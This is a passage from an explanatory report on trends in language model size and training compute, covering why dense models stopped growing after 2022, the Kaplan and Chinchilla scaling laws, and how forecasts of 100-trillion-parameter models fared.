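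Villalobos and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap in model sizes and could not rule out two. The first is that a single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs only had enough memory to train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Splitting a larger model across machines took a lot of engineering work, and a team that had done it might as well build a much larger model. The second is competition with GPT-3, which was ten times as large as its predecessors. Teams usually needed a model of similar size to beat it, but could use a small one for other aims. They find the second explanation better supported, but point out that Word2Vec made an earlier tenfold jump without leaving a gap.

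Sorting models by size and then measuring growth within each group tends to flatten both slopes, because it removes later models that were too large for the lower group and earlier models that were too small for the upper one. Villalobos and colleagues also warn that splitting a small sample this way risks overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. The flat trend above 70 billion parameters is therefore only moderately good evidence that growth had stopped.

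### Doubling times between dense record-holders

The sizes of successive record-holders avoid this problem, since nobody has to sort them into groups. They also answer a different question, about the largest model instead of the typical one. The doubling time between two models is the time between them divided by the number of doublings. GPT-3 was 1,496 times as large as GPT-1, which is 10.5 doublings in 23 months, or 2.2 months each. The same calculation for each step in the dense record gives:

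| Step | Growth | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 12.8-fold | 8 | 2.2 months |
| GPT-2 to Megatron-LM | 5.5-fold | 7 | 2.8 months |
| Megatron-LM to T5 | 1.3-fold | 1 | 2.5 months |
| T5 to Turing-NLG | 1.5-fold | 4 | 6.4 months |
| Turing-NLG to GPT-3 | 10.3-fold | 3 | 0.9 months |
| GPT-3 to MT-NLG | 3.0-fold | 17 | 10.6 months |
| MT-NLG to PaLM | 1.02-fold | 6 | more than 18 years |

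Growth slowed after GPT-3. From GPT-3 to PaLM, size tripled in 23 months, a doubling time of 14 months. A delay of a few weeks can greatly change the growth rate measured from one model to the next, but this slowdown is much too large to explain that way.

There is no doubling time to calculate for the years since PaLM unless Tele-FLM-1T counts as a record, in which case the doubling time is between two and three years.

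A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight sizes gives a doubling time of 3.9 months, close to the four months that Villalobos and colleagues found for all kinds of models. Its R² is 0.89, but a series of records can only rise, so a high R² is easy to get and doesn't show that the rise is exponential. The models fall below the line at both ends and mostly above it in the middle, as they would if growth were slowing down. GPT-1 is below the line by a factor of 3.6, GPT-3 is above it by a factor of 6.6, and PaLM is below it by a factor of 3.1.

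The first six models, from GPT-1 to GPT-3, fit an exponential better, with a doubling time of 2.4 months and an R² of 0.96. This period of less than two years is the only part of the record for dense models that an exponential describes well.

### Total parameters

Total parameter counts kept growing for longer because mixture-of-experts models became the largest. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's GShard, from 2020, at more than 600 billion parameters. The Switch Transformer and M6-10T followed in 2021, with 1.6 trillion and 10 trillion. A line fitted to these three models and the dense models up to GPT-3 has a doubling time of 2.3 months and an R² of over 0.96, and every model is within about a factor of four of it.

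The largest total parameter count grew roughly exponentially up to late 2021, but only because the largest models changed from dense models to mixtures of experts halfway through that period. The growth would look very different if measured by the number of parameters each model uses per token.

Growth has been less dramatic among models that people can download. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is 16 times as large as GPT-3, which amounts to four doublings in a little over six years, or one every 18 or 19 months. But it is only 1.75 times as large as the Switch Transformer, which came out five and a half years earlier, and that comparison gives a doubling time of almost seven years.

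Recent growth has been faster. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's previous model, gives a total of 1 trillion parameters in July 2025. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 reached 1.6 trillion before Kimi K3 appeared. The total grew 2.7-fold in the year from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, doubling about every eight months. A single year is too short to tell whether this is a new exponential trend.

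Kimi K3 also uses more parameters per token than its predecessor, 104 billion instead of 32 billion, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). It still uses fewer than GPT-3 did.

Several companies have announced large models before releasing them. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that Alibaba planned to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and NDTV reported that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion. Mistral plans to release the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 27 October, and the model is already open to the public in a preview, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). None of these would be larger than Kimi K3. Musk says xAI is training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, which would be larger, but planned models are weak evidence of a trend until people can use them.

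### Training compute

Training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as on model size, so it can keep growing when models do not. Epoch AI analyzed training compute data up to May 2024 and compared four curves: a single exponential, an exponential whose growth rate changes once, one that can also jump when the rate changes, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising.

Curves with more adjustable numbers nearly always fit better, so Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score with a penalty for each extra number. A lower score is better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

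| Models | Single exponential | One change of rate | Change with a jump | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 1,352 | 1,358 | 1,361 | 1,355 |
| Running top ten in compute, without two AlphaGo systems | 222 | 202 | 203 | 262 |
| Running top ten language models since 2017 | 151 | 136 | 136 | 170 |

For notable models overall, a single exponential fitted best, with growth of 4.1 times per year, but the difference was small and Epoch could not rule out that growth had accelerated. A slowdown fitted the leading models better. Among all systems, growth in the top ten fell to 4.2 times per year after about 2018. Among language models, it fell to 5.0 times per year around the middle of 2020, with a 90 percent interval from 3.1 to 7.3.

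Epoch explains the slowdown this way: language models started with little compute, and their compute grew unusually fast until they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around the launch of GPT-3, when the growth of dense models also slowed. Compute then kept growing at a new steady rate, but dense models, which had been doubling in size every 14 months, stopped growing.

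Epoch AI also checked the rate by extrapolating from GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of four times per year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, and growth of five times gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the same calculation gives between 4 and 8 × 10²⁵, and Epoch's estimate is 5 × 10²⁵. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch calculated the growth rate from data that included both models.

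The newest figure is almost the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page updated in late 2026, estimates that the compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's overview of findings gives a 90 percent interval of four to six times per year. The compute of the top five models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, but the largest dense model of known size is only three times as large as GPT-3.

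### Which curve fits which series

An exponential curve fits the largest total parameter count between 2018 and 2021 and the training compute of leading language models since about 2020, but no single type of curve fits all of these series.

The size of the typical notable model between 1952 and 2022 fits a piecewise exponential, which is a chain of exponentials with different rates. It grew slowly until 2018 and then much faster, though the data for the faster period mix two groups of models. A piecewise curve is also the best choice for the leading language models' compute if the years before 2020 are included.

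The dense record looks like a burst followed by a plateau. A piecewise exponential could also describe it, with size doubling about every two months, then every 14 months, then staying flat, but three rates and two break points are a lot to fit to eight models. A single exponential fits badly. Fitted to all eight dense models, it passes 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) parameters in 2026, about 20,000 times the size of PaLM.

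Erdil did not expect leading models to keep shrinking. In December 2024 he saw about a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation of models. Tenfold growth in that time would mean a doubling about every 11 months, so he thought that even if sizes started growing again, they would probably grow more slowly than they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

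### Selection and undisclosed sizes

Notable models may not be a fair sample. A language model often became notable by setting a record on a benchmark, and after GPT-3 the easiest way to do this was to make the model large. The criteria for notability have also changed. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists Epoch's current criteria, which include a training cost of over a million dollars. This criterion selects large models directly and may make growth look faster than it was among models in general.

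The objection is serious for the regressions but not for the record-holders. Omitting a small model from a database doesn't change the record, and a very large one is hard to overlook if its developer publishes its size. Epoch AI found that compute grew at similar rates for notable models, the top ten, and the best models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta taken separately, so the choice of sample doesn't seem to matter much for compute.

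Missing and inaccurate data are a bigger concern. Epoch AI's database had 3,731 models in late 2026, but according to its documentation, only 64 percent of them had a parameter count and 38 percent had a figure for training compute. Many entries are estimates. Our World in Data says even entries marked "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, and "speculative" ones by a factor of about 30. Over a 10,000-fold rise, a threefold error in the last value would change an estimated growth rate of five times per year to about four or six. Over a short period, the same error could change the estimate completely.

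Models may have kept growing unreported, since the leading companies stopped publishing sizes at about the time the dense record stopped rising. If GPT-4 has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, the total parameter count doubled about every 10 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If it has three times as many, the doubling time was 7 months, and if it has a third as many, 19 months. The revised estimate of 4.7 trillion total parameters for GPT-5.5 implies a doubling time of about 27 months since GPT-4, but the range for GPT-5.5 is wide enough to allow for a doubling every 12 months or for a model slightly smaller than GPT-4.

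Growth would still be slower than the old trend even if rumours of larger models were true. Before the release of GPT-6, TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* reported a rumour that it had 10 trillion parameters. The article gets other facts wrong, including which company made Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the number deserves little trust. If it were right, the doubling time since GPT-3 would be 13 months. Even if a secret model had 100 trillion parameters in 2026, the doubling time since GPT-3 would be eight months, nearly four times as long as between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

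## Why did dense models stop growing after 2022?

In 2022 developers learned that their largest models were much too big for the compute they had. By the time they had enough compute to train models of that size well, mixtures of experts could reach the same quality with less, so few developers had a reason to build a larger dense model. Demand for cheap, fast answers, which grew quickly after ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, also encouraged them to keep models small.

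### Two laws for spending compute

A developer with a fixed budget of training compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The best choice is the one with the lowest loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Researchers find it by training many small models and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, that they can extend to larger budgets.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how best to divide compute between parameters and training tokens, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In their law, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the optimal number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

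Developers increased model size even faster than Kaplan's law recommended. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and MT-NLG has 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3, roughly 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG took about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under Kaplan's law, the optimal model for that much compute is about twice the size of GPT-3, but MT-NLG is three times the size of GPT-3.

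At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the optimal size in three ways. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. Loss fell and then rose again as the models got larger, and the low points gave an exponent of 0.49. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

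L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. For any given compute budget, loss is lowest when the two penalties are in the same constant ratio, so N^α grows in proportion to D^β. Since N × D is proportional to compute, N then grows as compute to the power β / (α + β). The fitted values of 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β give an exponent of 0.46.

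All three results are close to one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the estimated optimal size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, far below Gopher's 280 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher's training had. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent and did better on 58 of 62 tasks. It also beat the more than seven times larger MT-NLG on several tests of common sense and reading.

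The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a slightly better optimizer and a modified tokenizer, and it may have seen more of the test material because it was trained on over four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only one pair of large models to compare at equal compute. But these limitations probably don't explain why a model a quarter of the size did better on nearly every test.

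### Why the laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it during training, and a run gives the best result if the decline ends when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues had set the decline to last about 130 billion tokens in every run. The losses they measured partway through a run were therefore higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

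This turned out to be a small part of the explanation. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated Kaplan's setup and changed it step by step:

| Setup | Exponent for optimal size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the final layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
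| Tuning the optimizer for each model size instead, with no decline | 0.50 |

(The first exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues corrected their raw result, 0.88, for batch size.)

The final layer turns a model's last vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Omitting it understates compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment, but by about 90 percent for the smallest. Training starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. In Kaplan's setup the warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, and small models needed extra text to get through it. This made the optimal amount of text look too high for small budgets, so it seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it does. The batch size was also too large for small models, which finished training after a few hundred steps.

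*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* offers a simpler explanation. In it, Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula, left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

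The two explanations give different weight to the causes, but both attribute Kaplan's high exponent to measurements on very small models and support a value near one half. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and found that Hoffmann's published formula fitted it poorly. The corrected constants give an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.46, closer to the results of Hoffmann's other two methods.

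### How a smaller optimum stopped growth

If training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range, the optimal model size grows each year by a factor of 4.5^0.73 = 3.0 under Kaplan's law and 4.5^0.5 = 2.1 under Hoffmann's. Under Hoffmann's law, models would therefore keep growing, but their size would double about every eleven months instead of in under eight.

Growth stopped because the largest models were already far above the new optimal size for their training compute. MT-NLG's training took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and under Hoffmann's law the best model for that much compute has only about 80 billion parameters. A model with 520 billion parameters, about the size of MT-NLG, becomes optimal at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 times MT-NLG's compute, with 11 trillion tokens of text. Leading developers reached that amount of compute only in 2023, since Epoch AI's estimates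 for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fall just below and just above it.

Llama 3.1 405B is a clear example of this effect. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 42 times the compute used to train MT-NLG, yet Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters and is still fairly close to Hoffmann's optimum.

The change in scaling law can therefore explain a pause until about the end of 2023, but not the lack of growth since. If training compute had kept growing 4.5-fold a year after Gemini Ultra, the optimal dense model would have about 5 trillion parameters by October 2026, but no developer is known to have built one that large.

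The figure of 5 trillion is very uncertain because it comes from extrapolating a law far beyond the models used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the optimal size seemed to grow more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so their law may overestimate the optimal size at larger budgets. *Skaling* (2026) fits a more flexible formula. At the compute used for leading models, its optimal ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the Chinchilla formula's by a factor of 100, which means a tenfold difference in model size for the same compute.

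### Cheap serving, overtraining and distillation

Both laws account only for training compute. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token that users send or receive. If many people use the model, training a smaller one on more text than is optimal under Hoffmann's law can reduce the total compute needed for training and use. Erdil lists this practice, called overtraining, first among his reasons why leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024.

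Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the best size when training and use both count. For a given loss, they minimized

6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens in use

In one example from Sardana and colleagues, users send and receive 10 trillion tokens over the life of a model with 30 billion parameters. Hoffmann's fitted formula, which favours more text than his other two methods, gives about 1.7 trillion training tokens for a model of this size. Training it takes about 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and running it for users takes 6.0 × 10²³. A model with 13.6 billion parameters reaches the same loss with 2.84 times as much training text. Training the smaller model takes more compute, at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, but running it takes only 2.7 × 10²³. Sardana and colleagues put the total saving in compute at 28 percent.

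Developers have since trained models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on 20, while the smallest models in Meta's first three Llama generations were trained on about 143, 286 and 1,875. The ratio also rose for larger models. Llama 3 70B is the same size as Llama 2 70B but was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, so its training took 7.5 times as much compute with no increase in parameters.

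Overtraining works, but each extra token helps less. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, and loss was still falling for the smallest at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much extra tokens would help. A developer relying on such a formula would make the model too small.

Demand for serving models can't have started the plateau, because ChatGPT appeared more than half a year after PaLM. It better explains the period that followed, when new leading models were probably much smaller than GPT-4.

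Distillation made this shrinking easier. A developer trains a large model, then trains a small one to match it, for example on text the large model generated. The small model can also learn from the probabilities the large one assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, but neither company has confirmed this. If he is right, the largest models in existence are larger than the ones on sale, because developers may never release the large models they distill from.

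### Reasoning and synthetic text

Models that reason before they answer write many tokens that the user never reads. Erdil gives the example of a model that writes ten reasoning tokens for each visible one. At 55 tokens per second, his upper figure for GPT-4 Turbo, the user would receive an average of five visible tokens per second, which is about as fast as people read. A smaller model can do the same amount of reasoning faster and at lower cost.

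Another way to use extra compute is to let a model attempt a problem several times. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt. For the same compute, a model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the smaller model's chance of solving the problem at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

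In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended Hoffmann's formula to include repeated attempts. They fitted the extended formula to 106 models and tested it on eight tasks. With a fixed budget for use, the optimal models were much smaller and trained on far more text than under Hoffmann's law. They then built heavily overtrained models, which did better than conventional ones, as the extended formula had predicted.

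This is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about leading models, because all the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a correct attempt helps a user only if someone can identify it. Erdil expects larger models to gain more from a growing reasoning budget, because small ones may fail to follow a long argument or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem. Reasoning might therefore favour small models when the budget is low, but larger ones as it grows.

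Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic training text instead of training larger models. Suppose a dense model with a trillion parameters generates the training text for a model with 100 billion. Generating a token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP, more than three times the 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP needed to train the smaller model on it. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, generation takes about 33 times as much compute as training. The developer can therefore use much more compute without changing the new model's size or its ratio of tokens to parameters. Erdil gives this as a reason for smaller models, but he doesn't estimate how much compute developers use for it.

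### How much compute sparsity saves

Mixtures of experts weaken the case for any large dense model, whatever the budget. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute a mixture of experts saves over a dense model that reaches the same loss. They work for Ant Group, which develops mixtures of experts itself, but their evidence is extensive, since they trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters.

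The compute saved by using a mixture of experts depended mostly on how small a share of the experts handled each token. Researchers used their results to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute, but it needed more memory because it had almost three times as many parameters in total.

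It is less clear whether the saving is as large for leading models. Tian and colleagues found that the saving grew with the training budget, but most of their measurements were between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and their largest test used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that the advantage shrank as models got larger. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Clark's team had trained every model on the same amount of text, which may have hidden some of the benefit. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mostly change the constants in a scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged. Under those conditions, the saving would be a roughly fixed factor at every scale.

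### One-time and lasting causes

The drop from Kaplan's optimum to Hoffmann's could happen only once, so, as Erdil argues, it gives no reason to expect further shrinking. Hoffmann's lower exponent does continue to slow growth, with the optimal size increasing about 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold.

Overtraining also reduces model size mostly as a one-time change if use and training text grow at the same rate. In Sardana's formula, the ratio between the two determines how much smaller the best model is, so a steady ratio makes each generation smaller than it would otherwise be by a similar factor, but sizes can still grow. Overtraining keeps slowing that growth only if use grows faster than training text. Erdil doubts that demand will jump again as it did after GPT-4. But reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, which raises use even if the number of questions stays the same.

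Distillation probably works in a similar way, since larger teacher models can train larger student models. Synthetic text keeps model size down for longer, but only as long as developers use a growing share of their compute to generate it.

Sparsity is the most lasting reason that dense models in particular stopped growing. Even a fixed saving in compute makes a mixture of experts the better choice in every new generation, unless memory is scarcer than compute. Sparsity doesn't stop total parameter counts from growing, and may even encourage that growth.

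The open models of 2025 and 2026 fit this account well. Their total parameter counts are growing again, as Erdil expected, but the largest are all mixtures of experts.

Tian and colleagues measured the sevenfold saving on a model less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. If it also held at Kimi K3's size, that model, which has 104 billion active parameters, would perform like a dense model with roughly 750 billion parameters trained on the same text. Such a dense model would be larger than PaLM but far below 5 trillion parameters.

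## What did forecasts of 100 trillion parameters assume, and how did they turn out?

Most forecasts of 100 trillion parameters assumed that models would keep doubling in size every few months, as they had between 2018 and 2020. Nvidia had forecast such models for 2023, but at the end of that year the largest dense model of known size was still PaLM, which is 185 times smaller. A few other systems reached 100 trillion parameters, but they used only a small share of their parameters at a time or ran just long enough to test the hardware.

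### The comparison with the brain

Much of the appeal of the number 100 trillion comes from rough estimates that the human brain has about that many synapses. A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and learning changes how strongly the signals get through. The weights in an artificial network do a loosely similar job, so people have often compared the number of weights with the number of synapses.

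Chipmakers compared parameters to the brain's synapses in their marketing. In an April 2021 keynote, Nvidia (2021) set its forecast of 100 trillion parameters beside the brain's roughly 125 trillion synapses, though it called this a "very loose comparison". Cerebras (2021), a start-up that builds unusually large AI chips, was less careful when it announced the first "brain-scale" AI hardware that August. It put the number of synapses at about 100 trillion and described parameters as "synapse equivalents".

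Nobody knows precisely how many synapses the brain has. It has about 86 billion neurons, and each is commonly estimated to have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 86 to 860 trillion. Some estimates reach 1,000 trillion. A target of 100 trillion is near the bottom of this range, and a brain-sized model could need ten times as many parameters. At the growth rate in Nvidia's keynote, models would grow tenfold in only about eight months.

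A more serious problem is that a synapse and a parameter do different things. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed after training, whereas the effect of a synapse depends on the signals that arrived moments earlier and on the surrounding chemistry, and keeps changing throughout life. A dense model also multiplies by every weight for every token, while most neurons fire only occasionally, so most synapses are idle at any given moment. In this respect the brain is more like a mixture of experts than a dense model.

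Matching the brain's synapse count also doesn't give a system the brain's abilities. A recommender system built to rank videos can't hold a conversation, even if it has 100 trillion parameters.

### Nvidia's forecast

In the keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. He expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023. The slide behind him, which Nvidia also published, carried the line "100 trillion parameters models by 2023" and plotted seven models:

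| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ELMo | 94 million |
| BERT-Large | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | 17.2 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion |

Huang's growth rate matches the growth from ELMo to GPT-3, the first and last models on this list. GPT-3 came out 27 months after ELMo and is about 1,860 times as large, which is 10.9 doublings, or one every 2.5 months. In the same speech, he compared GPT-3 with Google's original transformer of 2017, which had 65 million parameters, and said models had grown 3,000-fold in three years. That is a slower rate, with a doubling every 3.1 months.

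Model size had already fallen behind this trend when Huang spoke. Doubling every 2.5 months would have produced a model with 3.7 trillion parameters in the eleven months since GPT-3's release. GPT-3 was still the largest dense model, and even the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had only 1.6 trillion parameters. Huang's forecast in effect counted the doublings from the date of his keynote, which leads to 100 trillion parameters in March 2023. Counted from GPT-3's release, the same rate leads to 100 trillion in April 2022.

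Nvidia did not say that the models would be dense, although all seven on the slide were. If mixture-of-experts models count, the forecast for 2022 came true early, because Alibaba described M6-10T in 2021. The forecast for 2023 came true only if it is read very loosely, to include recommender systems and hardware tests. Both forecasts were wrong by a wide margin for dense models like those on the slide.

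Nvidia's own figures were a reason to doubt the forecast. Huang said that a model with one trillion parameters would take three to four months to train on Selene, then the fifth-fastest supercomputer. A dense model with 100 trillion would take a hundred times as long on the same amount of text, or 25 to 33 years. The forecast therefore depended on far larger computers. Nvidia had an obvious interest in predicting them, and Huang went on to say that the world would need lots of the company's systems.

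His colleague Bryan Catanzaro, who led Nvidia's applied deep learning research, was more cautious about costs. In a talk summarised in Nvidia's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*, he warned that economics was starting to constrain language models. According to the summary, GPT-3 cost about $12 million to train, and parameter counts were doubling every two months. Catanzaro thought a single model might soon need more than a billion dollars' worth of computer time, and said such a model would have to "reinvent an entire company" to be worth it. If cost rises in proportion to size, a billion dollars pays for a dense model with about 15 trillion parameters. Cheaper computing would raise this number, but a larger model would also need more training text.

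Models would have fallen far short of 100 trillion parameters even without the discovery, in 2022, that smaller models trained on more text were better. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 160 times as much compute as GPT-3 by Epoch AI's estimate. Under Kaplan's older law, which favoured large models, that increase would have raised the optimal size about 40-fold, from 175 billion to 7 trillion parameters.

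### The GPT-4 rumour

The best-known prediction of 100 trillion parameters was about GPT-4. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, made it in an interview for the Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (Knight, 2021). Feldman was promoting hardware that could supposedly run a network with 120 trillion connections. He said that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood that GPT-4 "will be about 100 trillion parameters" and would not be ready for several years.

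This was weak evidence, because Feldman did not work at OpenAI and a model of that size would have been an ideal use for his product. His company, Cerebras, had not trained anything so large either. Feldman said it had tested its system with "synthetic parameters", meaning placeholder numbers, because no real model of that size existed.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* is a first-hand account of how the claim spread. The newsletter's author had repeated it in September 2021 under a headline that stated it as fact. He also changed Feldman's "several years" to "a few years", which made it easier to believe that Feldman meant the model OpenAI was about to release. The 2021 article drew about 100,000 views. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number at an online meetup, where he had asked the audience not to share what he told them. The newsletter's author did not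 publish a correction until April 2022.

The rumour spread much more widely after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. People posted a chart with a small circle for GPT-3 and an enormous one for GPT-4, and two of the posts on Twitter reached 5 million views between them. In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman whether the chart was accurate. He answered "No" and called the rumour mill ridiculous, according to the machine-made transcript in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023). Futurism quotes him as calling the 100-trillion claim "complete bullshit", but that phrase isn't in the transcript. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, mocked the chart by posting a parody of it.

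Outside estimates usually put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, less than 2% of the rumoured 100 trillion, which supports the denial. A month after GPT-4's release, Altman said the industry was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (Meyer 2023, in Fortune).

### How the doubling time sets the date

The calculation behind these forecasts is simple. If a model has S parameters and sizes double every T months, then

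months until 100 trillion = T × log₂(100 trillion / S)

From GPT-3, the target is 9.2 doublings away, and the date then depends on T. The following table uses growth rates from different stretches of the historical record:

| Starting point | Source of the rate | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 2.2 months | 9.2 | early 2022 |
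| GPT-3, May 2020 | Nvidia's keynote | 2.5 months | 9.2 | April 2022 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | all notable models, 2018 to 2022 | 4 months | 9.2 | mid-2023 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | notable models below 20 billion parameters | 8 months | 9.2 | mid-2026 |
| PaLM, April 2022 | dense record, GPT-3 to PaLM | 14 months | 7.5 | early 2031 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | total parameters, Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | 8 months | 5.2 | end of 2029 |
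| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 18.5 months | 5.2 | mid-2034 |

In a forecast that starts from GPT-3, each month added to the doubling time delays the date of a 100-trillion-parameter model by about nine months. The target matters much less, because raising it from 100 to 200 trillion adds one doubling, which takes four months at the rate for all notable models.

A forecaster could have defended any of these growth rates with real data. The doubling times of four and eight months come from the same collection of models, but the eight-month figure excludes models above 20 billion parameters. That exclusion alone makes the forecast date three years later. A forecast date is therefore hard to judge unless the forecaster states which models the growth rate is based on.

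Forecasts that assume slower growth are not necessarily more reliable. If the dense record had kept doubling every 14 months after PaLM, the largest dense model would have nearly 8 trillion parameters by October 2026. No dense model of known size is close to that, so the early 2031 date this rate gives for 100 trillion parameters already looks too soon. The dates extrapolated from Kimi K3 are based on total parameters and do not apply to dense models.

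In a December 2024 essay, Erdil calculated that models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then if they had kept growing at the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He estimated that the leading models had only 200 billion and 400 billion.

### Any model, or a dense one?

Two questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, show how much the answer depends on whether the model must be dense. The older one, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020), covered any deep-learning model. It opened on 22 February 2020, when the largest dense language model was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. Reaching 100 trillion before 2026 required the largest model to grow almost 5,900-fold, doubling every five to six months.

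The question resolved "yes" on 28 March 2022, nearly four years before the deadline. By then 203 people had made forecasts, and their combined probability was 90 percent.

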